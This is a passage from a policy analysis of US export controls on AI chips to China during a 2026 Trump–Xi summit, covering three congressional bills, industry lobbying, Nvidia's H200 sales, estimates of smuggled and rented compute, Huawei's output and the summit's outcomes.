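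Those remarks make it hard to blame Lutnick alone. Trump could have ordered Commerce to list Megaspeed at any time, and by Xi's visit he had reportedly approved action twice without making sure it happened. This hesitation also weakens the case for selling chips. Dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to cut off the supply, and Lutnick thought even restricting suspected smugglers was too provocative.

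### No public position on the bills

When Xi arrived, the administration had not said publicly whether it supported the three bills in the defense package. In January, Sacks had replied "Correct" to a social media post that called an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act an attack on presidential authority, but he was only one adviser and had since left the job. Trump's nominee to oversee export controls promised in July to work closely with allies and Congress to keep the controls effective, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

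Staying silent had advantages for the White House. Opposing the bills would have contradicted Desai's claim about rigorous controls and put Trump at odds with senior Republicans before the midterm elections. Supporting them would have limited his freedom to bargain just as Xi arrived. The cabinet split probably also made it harder to agree on a position, since the Overwatch Act would have required Lutnick's department to justify each H200 sale to Congress. None of the bills would have forced Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

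## What did the chip and AI companies want?

Most of the industry wanted Congress to drop the three bills. In a letter on 3 September 2026, almost three weeks before Xi landed, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and other trade groups asked the Armed Services Committees of both houses to strip the bills from the defense bill. ITI is a Washington lobby group with 80 member companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported all three bills and quit ITI over its efforts to block them.

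The groups argued that the bills would make foreign buyers distrust American technology, harm American diplomacy and cost American companies business abroad.

### Would tracking scare off foreign buyers?

The argument about trust applies mainly to the Chip Security Act. According to Roll Call, the letter says that "merely creating the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm. ITI senior vice president Mike Flynn had used almost the same words in March in a DQIndia opinion piece, *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He expected Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free", forcing friendly governments to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private.

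Flynn called these governments' worries "unfounded", so his complaint was that the law would encourage a false belief. That makes the complaint hard to test. He pointed out that some countries were replacing American software with open-source alternatives and that others had banned certain American products from government offices. Those losses are real, but they involved software and happened without any law on chip tracking.

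He had a better point about the version of the bill then before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is being used for. A bank or a foreign ministry may accept Washington knowing which country its servers are in, but it would object to reports on what it runs on them.

The sponsors can answer that the bill requires much less than its critics fear. Huizenga's June text gives Commerce no mandate to require kill switches, and it allows audits in place of software. According to NBC News, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology argued in a June letter to congressional leaders that better verification would make American chip companies more competitive, partly by assuring customers and manufacturers that they were following the rules. Their support is weak evidence of that benefit because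 they could expect new business from a tracking law.

Limited Chinese supply is a stronger answer to ITI's warning. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Even on the higher Huawei figure, American output would be 43 times as large. Chinese AI companies already complain that they can't get enough chips, so a government that wanted Chinese chips without tracking in 2026 would have had trouble buying many. The warning is more plausible for the 2030s, if Huawei has chips to spare by then.

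That summer the Trump administration, rather than Congress, gave foreign buyers a serious reason to worry. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and the company abruptly disabled both models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that buyers would now expect the government to treat future OpenAI and Google models the same way (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026).

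That episode partly supports ITI's argument, since customers who have just seen a service disappear may react badly to a tracking law. But it also shows that the government could already cut off foreign customers overnight, so a yearly inventory of chips in a Malaysian data centre adds little to that risk.

### Diplomacy and the MATCH Act

The groups told Congress that Cotton's bill would "directly undermine American diplomatic engagement" by making American products look untrustworthy. This mostly repeats the first argument but applies it to foreign ministries instead of customers. The diplomatic objection to the MATCH Act is more substantial, as the Dutch protests on behalf of ASML showed.

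ITI did not object to the aim of the MATCH Act. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, prepared for the same June hearing, Flynn (2026) complains that companies in allied countries can sell chipmaking tools to Chinese firms on the Entity List while American competitors cannot. He says China even uses imported DUV machines to help develop its own EUV machines. He calls this a prime example of how little the United States can achieve with controls that other countries don't share, which is also an argument for Ricketts's bill.

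Flynn and the sponsors disagreed over what to do about a reluctant ally. Both wanted Washington to negotiate joint controls, but the sponsors also wanted a deadline and a penalty, since years of talks had not stopped ASML from repairing machines in China. Flynn's approach avoids a quarrel with the Netherlands but gives it little reason to agree. ITI could reasonably reply that a government under threat may cooperate less on other matters, including smuggling investigations, where BIS needs its help.

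### Lost sales and an "eternity" of 18 months

ITI's commercial argument is that if the bills reduced foreign sales, American chip companies would have less to spend on the next generation of chips. Flynn cites industry figures showing that about three-quarters of the companies' 2023 sales were outside the United States, and he says they reinvest much of that revenue at home.

The three-quarters share is for the whole world, though. The Overwatch Act's ban covers only five countries, and BIS was already refusing to license the chips the act would ban. Sales of weaker chips are at more risk, but Nvidia was earning very little from the H200 in China. The Chip Security Act would affect far more customers, but American companies would lose those sales only if buyers resented audits enough to go elsewhere.

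The letter called the 18 months of the Overwatch Act's ban "an eternity". Axios wrongly described the 18 months as the period for reviewing licences. In his testimony, Flynn explained the industry's objection to such a period. He did not want Congress to fix technical limits in law for years ahead, because it could not know what chips companies would be making by the end, whereas BIS could revise its own limits as the technology changed.

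He is right about the pace. If the bill became law in December 2026, the H200 would be more than three years old when the ban ended, and Nvidia would probably regard the B200 as an old product too. The sponsors wanted this result, because a fixed limit on Chinese purchases widens the American lead every year as American companies keep buying newer chips. Banks said that the winner of the AI race would "determine the future of global military superiority" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), and an estimate of lost revenue will not persuade anyone who believes that.

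As an alternative, ITI also proposed that Congress give BIS more money and staff. Flynn backed a proposed increase of $215 million, or 90 per cent, in the bureau's budget for fiscal year 2027, and several smaller bills on licensing and enforcement. More inspectors would surely help, and Congress could fund them and pass the three bills as well. But Commerce's reluctance to act against Megaspeed suggests that money was not the only problem.

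### Which companies stood to lose?

ITI's spokesperson told Axios that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position" of its membership. That is surprising because the members' commercial interests differ widely. The table shows the bills' likely effects on each type of company, based on the bills' texts and not on company statements.

| Companies | AI Overwatch Act | Chip Security Act | MATCH Act |
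|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Harder to sell H200-class chips to China; no Blackwell sales there during the ban | New duties on chips sold abroad | Possible gain, because Huawei would find it harder to make competing chips |
| Cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Possible gain from easier exports to their own data centres overseas | Light, if BIS accepts their own attestations; heavy, if it asks about customers' workloads | Little direct effect |
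| AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Gain, because Chinese competitors would have less computing power | Gain, if less smuggling follows | Gain, but slowly |

Only the chip designers have an obvious reason to fight the Overwatch Act, and they might profit from the MATCH Act, which would stop Huawei's suppliers from getting their machines repaired. If Sacks was right that Huawei picks up the orders Nvidia loses, Nvidia should welcome that restriction.

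Part of the explanation may be how trade associations work. A member with a lot at stake argues hard, and members with a little to gain seldom think it worth a fight with a supplier or customer. Google also has competing interests, since it designs chips, rents out computing power and develops models. And the members all dislike Congress setting technical rules. Flynn warned the Senate that regulating one layer of the industry affects all the others, and a company like OpenAI may suspect that if Congress writes limits on chips into law, it will do the same for models.

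TechNet, a lobby for technology executives, was also wary. According to TechNet, its president, Linda Moore, said before an April House committee session on export controls that some of the bills failed to protect national security without hurting competitiveness. O'Bagy, who leads its AI policy work, accepted that many of the proposals had legitimate aims but urged Congress to move cautiously.

### Why Anthropic broke with the others

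Anthropic had stated its reasons publicly well before it left ITI. In December 2025 its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up in AI. This was the point he most wanted senators to remember. He also thought the Biden administration had acted too slowly, so his criticism wasn't limited to Trump.

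The word "controllable" matters because China has plenty of skilled researchers and electricity, and the United States can do little about either, but it can affect how many good chips China has. Chhabra's argument applies both to chips China buys and to chips it makes, which explains why Anthropic supported the MATCH Act as well as the two bills on chips.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips, so the bills would restrain its competitors and do little direct harm to its own business. The American security agencies' advisory accusing two of those competitors, Moonshot and MiniMax, came out on the day the break with ITI became public. None of this shows that the stated reasons were insincere, and OpenAI, which had similar interests, stayed in ITI.

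Anthropic had already split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation, Axios reported. In July 2026 it was also the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its break over export controls let the bills' sponsors name a leading American AI company that wanted the controls, which made it harder for ITI to claim that the whole industry saw them as a threat to American leadership.

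### Who else lobbied for the bills

Supporters of export controls had been organising since at least June, when security experts wrote to Congress in favour of putting the controls in the defense bill. Their letter, FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), called the American lead in AI "real but fragile" and cited press reports of smuggling. In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, welcomed the news that all three bills would go into the Senate package. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* called this a major step towards protecting America's competitive edge.

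*Pass the Chip Security Act*, in the conservative newspaper Washington Examiner, described one smuggling case in detail. The defendants had allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. The case is a good argument for the signal-timing method in the Chip Security Act, because a dummy with the right label might fool an inspector but couldn't sign a random number with a real chip's secret key. It is a weaker argument for the whole bill, which would let BIS rely on inspections alone.

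For Republicans in Congress, the most useful support probably came from three conservative groups: American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action. They wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to ask that the final defense bill include all three measures. Their letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, agrees with the industry that American dominance in chips is valuable, but concludes that the country therefore shouldn't sell adversaries the means to challenge it. It also quotes Trump's own AI Action Plan in support, so a Republican could vote for the bills and claim to be carrying out the president's policy.

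The choice of recipients made sense because House leaders would have a large say in whether these bills failed, as the GAIN AI Act had.

Reports differed on how the White House regarded the bills. Semafor listed it among their opponents when reporting the conservatives' letter. Curi wrote that the bills had entered the Senate package after "White House technical assistance", which usually means comments on drafting. Officials often give such help on bills they dislike, to make them less troublesome, so both reports could be accurate.

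The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, wrote to the Armed Services Committees on 6 October, after Xi had left. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) starts with the provisions the Chamber liked, including multi-year defense contracts and an extension of the law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The first change it requests concerns limits on share buybacks by defense contractors. The Chamber also supported language against organized retail crime in the same manager's amendment that carried the chip bills. A company might have wanted one part of the amendment removed and another protected, which made it awkward to oppose the whole amendment.

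### Nvidia during the visit

By September, Nvidia routinely answered its critics by saying that the Chinese military had not bought its chips and that its H200 licences had not generated much interest.

Nvidia's first reply covers only purchases, which is less than critics were worried about. A military laboratory could use chips without buying them, by renting them from a Chinese cloud company or getting a civilian institute to do the work. Even if Nvidia is right about purchases, it could still have no reliable way of knowing who used the chips.

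Nvidia's statement about demand was misleading without some context. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but Chinese customs officers were still blocking deliveries, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The applications to sell China 3.4 million AI chips had to come with purchase orders, so Chinese companies must have wanted a great many, even if some ordered more than they expected to receive. Their government had lost interest, or at least wanted them to buy Chinese chips.

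In Washington, Nvidia was defending the right to make sales that Beijing was blocking. Even if Trump had relaxed the controls, only Xi could have let the chips through Chinese customs, which gave Huang a good reason to want to be near the talks.

Stan reported five days before the state dinner of 24 September that Huang, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple were expected to attend. Johnson had also mentioned a possible White House meeting with the heads of AI companies, though his office would not give details. Huang and Cook had travelled to Beijing with Trump in May, with Huang joining late. The US trade representative said afterwards that the two governments had not discussed chip export controls there. Warren's picture of Huang at the negotiating table therefore went beyond what was publicly known, though the dinner would give him a chance to speak to Xi.

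## What does the evidence say about selling AI chips to China?

By the end of May 2026, Washington had approved the sale of enough AI chips to China to nearly double the computing power that Chinese companies lawfully owned, but Beijing let in only a fraction of them. Chinese developers had already gained more computing power from smuggled chips, and probably more still from chips they rented abroad. Most of these comparisons rest on estimates, and some could be off by a factor of two or more.

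### How much computing power would the sales add?

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so it counts as one H100, though the extra memory makes it better at running large models.

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but excludes smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch total of 20 million H100-equivalents for the leading chip designers, so the Chinese share comes to a little over one million. Including smuggled chips and chips rented over the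 internet, ChinaTalk estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

The table compares these totals with the 879,000 chips that BIS approved. It counts every approved chip as an H200, which slightly understates their total computing power because some were AMD's stronger MI325X. The output forecasts are the Institute for Progress figures that Feith gave the Senate, converted at 2.3 H100s to one B300.

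| Compared with | Size in H100-equivalents | The approved chips would equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Chinese companies lawfully owned, end of 2025 | Just over 1 million | More than four-fifths |
| All computing power available to China, smuggled and rented included | About 2.8 million | Nearly a third |
| Huawei's forecast output for 2026 | 140,000 to 365,000 | Two to six times |
| American companies' forecast output for 2026 | Nearly 16 million | Under 6 per cent |

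The number of approvals is the most reliable figure here because it comes from BIS's records. The Huawei forecast comes from an institute that opposes the sales, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* supports it, putting Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. The January rule allowed only a few more chips than BIS approved. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), also from the Institute for Progress, estimated that the rule could permit at most one million.

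On these figures, the sales would leave the American lead largely intact, which supports the administration's case. But they would also give Chinese developers at least twice what Huawei could make for them in a year, and the critics are more convincing when they argue that this is not a small amount.

### Did China buy the chips?

Nvidia's statement that its H200 licences had attracted little interest was accurate for the early summer. In the three months to 26 July, shipments of Hopper chips to China made up less than 1 per cent of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million, according to its quarterly report to American securities regulators (Nvidia, 2026).

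In the filing, Nvidia blames the Chinese government for restricting the sales and says it had been "unable to sell all the products for which we have licenses". In the first half of its financial year, Nvidia took a $400 million charge for H200 stock and orders it no longer expected to need.

The figure of less than 1 per cent was already going out of date when Xi arrived. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was 2.2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

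How many chips that represents depends on the price, which Nvidia doesn't disclose. If it charged between $25,000 and $35,000 for each H200, it sold between 70,000 and 130,000 chips over the two quarters, or 8 to 15 per cent of the number approved. That is consistent with AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, which reports that several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

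The same story reports that another 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same prices, the stockpile would be worth at least $15 billion, more than four times the two quarters' combined licensed sales. Nvidia might still have owned some of the chips, or sold them through companies it doesn't count as Chinese. But the 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people, and the sales Nvidia reported to shareholders are better evidence.

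Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. At list prices, those cards were worth over $35 billion, more than ten times the value of the licensed Hopper sales.

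Beijing was rationing the better chip. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could buy limited quantities for training new models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. For inference (running a finished model for its users), officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. The division makes sense because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work closely together, which is where Chinese hardware and software are weakest. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

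Beijing declined to let companies buy in bulk, which counts against Sacks's theory that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Most of the chips had not arrived, so there was also little support for critics who expected the January rule to transform Chinese AI within a year.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume. Nvidia also left them out of its sales forecast for the next quarter, but that means little on its own, because its August forecast had assumed no Chinese sales of data-centre processors and it then sold $2.4 billion worth there. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is more significant, but she gave no reason. Technopolis News describes the halt as Nvidia's choice, but Beijing's import limits could explain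 it just as well.

### Do the sales pay for American research?

Nvidia's accounts provide little evidence for the argument, made by supporters of the sales, that Chinese revenue helps American companies design better chips. In the quarter to July, the company spent $7.1 billion on research and development and $19.7 billion on buying back its own shares. With that much money to return to shareholders, Nvidia is not holding back research for lack of Chinese customers.

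The H200 sales were also less profitable than they look. Nvidia could not pass any of the 25 per cent tariff on to its Chinese customers, so it paid all of it. If customs officials valued the chips at their selling price, the government would have collected about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of sales.

Rush Doshi, who directs the China programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a related objection the day after Trump announced the policy, at a press briefing the Council published as *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He argued that Nvidia could earn the same money by selling chips to American companies, and that every chip sold to China was potentially one fewer for the United States. Nvidia confirmed in its filing that it faced supply constraints in 2026, but didn't say whether H200s for China would use the scarce parts, so Doshi's first point is better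 supported than his second.

### How many chips are smuggled?

Estimates of chip smuggling rely on the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found and a guess about how many others remain hidden. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) fitted a statistical model to known cases and estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year. The full range was 1 to 40 per cent.

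Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer study, covers a longer period and finds a larger total. It estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range assumes that almost all smuggling has come to light, while the high end assumes that most of it has not.

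Epoch has also looked for smuggling in trade statistics, which don't depend on anyone getting caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Dealers would produce such a gap if they hid shipments from the Malaysian authorities and declared them on arrival. But trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the $3.2 billion gap supports the larger estimate without proving it.

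The biggest American prosecution involves similar sums. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment over an alleged scheme to send Chinese customers more than $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips, according to FDD Action. At $35,000 per B200, the price FDD Action's briefers gave, that money would buy about 70,000 chips, or fewer after accounting for the other server parts. Prosecutors still have to prove the allegations, but a single case of this size makes it hard to argue that smuggling is a minor problem.

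There is therefore good evidence that smuggling is extensive, although its exact scale is uncertain. This evidence helps the sponsors of the Chip Security Act most.

People disagree about whether smuggling shows that the controls work. FDD Action's briefers argued that it does, because Beijing would not need a black market if it could buy openly. A sceptic could reply that a ban is weak if it lets through a third of China's computing power. Craig Singleton, one of the briefers, suggested judging the controls by whether they create "strategic friction" for Beijing, and by that standard prices are the most useful evidence. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million) in China by October 2026. At that price, Chinese developers could still get the chips but could afford far fewer of them.

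### How much do Chinese developers rent abroad?

Nobody publishes a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and the estimates are weaker than those for smuggling. An essay from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates how many chips are available to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million. Chinese customers compete with everyone else for these, so 9 million is an upper limit far above what they actually use.

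Subtraction gives a rough estimate of how much computing power Chinese developers rent. If China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, lawfully owns a little over one million and has smuggled in 660,000, about one million remain, and most of those would be rented. These estimates come from different researchers and each has a wide margin of error, so the true figure could easily be half or double. ChinaTalk does say that rented and Chinese-made chips supply most of the country's computing power. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese developers got far more computing power in 2026 from renting than from the licensed H200s.

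Financial analysts also think the business is large. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that BIS's November rule on foreign data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. That averages $11 billion to $15.5 billion a quarter, about five times what Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China in its best quarter. The forecast probably overstates the Chinese share because it includes some sales to data centres that have only a few Chinese customers and would rather not certify anything.

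Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell, an Nvidia product that combines Blackwell chips with a separate processor. China is not allowed to import it. The outlet doesn't say what the signs are, and the claim needs a better source. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training might have happened in data centres outside China. Reuters reported in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China.

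A model's quality doesn't depend on whether its developer rented the chips or smuggled them. But if the estimates of rental are right, rental is the larger channel, and neither a ban on exporting Blackwell chips to China nor a law on tracking them would close it.

Some critics of the H200 sales thought renting was the better way to supply China. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations argued at the December briefing that an American cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, and that each contract renewal gives Washington a chance to renegotiate. Washington has no such chance once a chip is sold. Her argument applies best to American-run data centres, where the operator knows the customer, and less well to a Malaysian firm that rents to anyone who pays.

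### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

American developers still had a small lead in late 2026, with their best public models some months ahead of the best Chinese ones. At the December 2025 briefing, Chris McGuire had put Chinese models "several months behind" and thought they could get much closer to the frontier, and perhaps reach it, if China could buy unlimited computing power.

A short gap between American and Chinese models can support either side. Opponents of the controls can argue that four years of restrictions have gained the United States only a few months, while supporters can argue that China would have caught up without them. We can't tell which is right because we can't observe how Chinese models would have developed with free access to chips. Chinese developers have also had help from smuggled chips, rented chips and, if the American security agencies are right, distillation.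 The gap therefore reflects the effect of leaky controls and is weak evidence of what tighter ones would do.

There is better evidence that the chip shortage is real. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Developers may have reasons to complain in public, but Chinese buyers have also been paying three times the earlier price for H200 servers, which people rarely do for a chip they can replace. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) adds that Chinese-made chips were spread among many developers and often had defects, which makes it harder to assemble enough good ones for a single large training run.

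A chip shortage can also hold back a company whose models are nearly as good as its rivals'. FDD Action's briefers estimated in April 2026 that running one copy of Anthropic's Mythos model takes 25 to 50 B200 chips. A Chinese company that received 10,000 H200s, the equivalent of about 4,400 B200s, could run between 90 and 175 copies of a model that size. Each copy can serve many users at once, but the company would have to divide its chips between serving paying customers, running experiments and training its next model.

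Even so, Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide rose from about 1 per cent in 2025 to about 30 per cent in 2026, according to the same briefing. Many of the models are free to download, and restricting China's supply of chips does little to stop users abroad from running them on their own hardware, which is often Nvidia's.

Overall, the evidence favours supporters of controls on a narrow point, that the restrictions make Chinese developers spend more and leave them with less computing power. It doesn't establish how many months this has set them back.

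### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Market figures give some support to Sacks's fear that Chinese customers would turn to Huawei. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI processors as Nvidia's share dropped. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but Nvidia's share has clearly fallen.

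American controls were not the only cause. The Chinese government was also pushing data centres to use domestic chips, and FDD Action points out that Xi's drive for technological independence began before nearly all the American restrictions. When Washington offered China H200s, which were better than any chip Huawei could make, Beijing still held most of them back to protect its own industry. Doshi said China had not requested the earlier release of the H20 either. If Beijing will limit its purchases whatever Washington allows, lifting the controls would win back less of the market than Sacks hoped.

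Beijing can steer customers to Huawei more easily than Huawei can supply them. Huawei was reportedly aiming for 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, but FDD Action's briefers put actual shipments of one model, the 910C, at about 800,000. They compared this with five million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each considerably more powerful. McGuire, working from the two companies' published plans, expected Huawei's 2026 chip to be worse than its 2025 one and did not expect Huawei to offer a chip as capable as Nvidia's H200 until 2028.

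Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia in total output, measured in computing power. If Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, its output could drop from under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent in 2028. Huawei's output would still grow, but more slowly than Nvidia's. Epoch says export controls limit the most important ways Huawei could expand.

These controls therefore seem to affect Huawei in opposite ways. A ban on selling Nvidia chips gives it more customers, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can make. As long as Huawei can sell everything it produces, extra customers mostly raise prices and lengthen queues, though the profits could pay for better chips later. This makes the case for the MATCH Act stronger than the case for banning chip sales alone, at least for the next few years.

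The forecast depends heavily on memory. According to FDD Action, the Chinese memory maker CXMT was trying to produce, by the end of 2026, an advanced form of the fast memory that AI chips need. FDD Action's briefers saw no easy way for Congress to stop it. If CXMT succeeds on a large scale, Huawei could do much better than 1 per cent.

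## What did Trump and Xi agree, and what did they leave out?

Trump and Xi extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They announced nothing about AI chips, and US trade representative Jamieson Greer said chip licences had not been part of the talks. But extending the truce also postponed a decision on one American export control, the Affiliates Rule, which stayed suspended.

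### Two accounts of the result

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the extension on 23 September, after meeting Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and a day before the presidents' talks. Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed whether they could reach "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), but Bessent did not promise one by January.

Both governments published a list of results as the visit ended, the United States in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the two lists and adds what officials said over the following days.

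| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Extended to 10 January 2027 | Extended, with no date in the eight points; the commerce ministry confirmed 10 January on 28 September |
| Tariffs | Cuts on about $30 billion of goods, with lists of products | An "arrangement" for $30 billion of reciprocal cuts, which the commerce ministry said the two sides would discuss |
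| Coal | China to import at least 10 million tonnes from the United States in 2027 and 2028 | Not in the eight points; the commerce ministry welcomed the imports later |
| Rare earths | Talks continue, to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels" | Not in the eight points |
| AI | An incident channel and a dialogue, with "super intelligence" as the agreed name for the technology | The same channel and dialogue, under the name "AI" |
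| AI chips | Not part of the negotiations, according to Greer | Not in the eight points |

The tariff cuts apply mostly to goods that neither government considers sensitive, such as farm products and holiday decorations (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Greer said the two sides would also keep some of these goods out of future trade disputes. An economist at the French bank Natixis told Fortune (2026) that American exporters could gain more than Chinese ones, because $30 billion is about 28 per cent of American exports to China but only about 10 per cent of Chinese exports to the United States. This approach works for maize and medical equipment, but it would be hard to extend to AI chips, which both governments consider strategic.

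The American claim about rare earths should be read with some caution because China did not repeat it. In May the White House had announced that China would address shortages of rare earths and other minerals, but S&P Global (2026) found no mention of this in Beijing's follow-up statements. Four months later the two governments were still working on the shortages.

### Did they discuss chips?

Greer told CNBC on 25 September that conversations about the small number of high-quality chips that need licences were "not really happening in these negotiations". He called those chips "the crown jewels of American technology", according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026). Five days earlier, Bessent had proposed the AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and also kept chip controls out of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed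 an AI incident alert system to China*.

"Not really" leaves room for a passing mention, and Greer was describing the trade negotiations, not everything the two presidents said over three days. It is also unclear which chips he meant. If Blackwell, his answer matches the administration's policy of refusing to sell those chips to China. But the H200 needs a licence too, and BIS had already approved hundreds of thousands of chips of that class for Chinese buyers. In January Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had defended those sales by calling the H200 "suboptimal", which is hard to square with "crown jewels". Greer's remark is therefore more reassuring about Blackwell than about the H200.

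None of China's eight points contradicts Greer. But Beijing still did not accept the controls, and The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) notes that China has criticised American semiconductor restrictions for constraining its companies. One likely reason for leaving the H200 out is that Chinese customs officers were already blocking most of those Washington had approved, so Chinese negotiators would have gained little by asking for more. They had better reasons to want Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines, but neither government announced any change on those.

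Trump's comments don't settle the matter. Before the talks, he said that he and Xi would discuss security, technology and AI. He also posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", but he was referring to AI regulation, not chip sales.

Some observers had expected a different kind of chip deal. In early September, ICAS (2026), a Washington think tank that studies US–China relations, listed "meaningful volumes" of H200 purchases by companies such as ByteDance and Tencent among the items for the summit. Such purchases would have been a concession by Beijing, since Washington had already agreed to the sales. The two governments announced none. Nvidia's licensed sales to China rose that quarter, but Beijing had reportedly started allowing limited purchases in July, which could explain the increase without a secret bargain at the summit.

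### The export control inside the truce

The Affiliates Rule would have come back into force in November. On 9 November BIS published its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason and did not mention the truce, but the truce ends on the same date.

China extended its suspension of controls the same day, also until January 10. The suspended controls cover five rare earths, some of the technology and equipment for processing them, and some battery and graphite materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) adds industrial diamonds.

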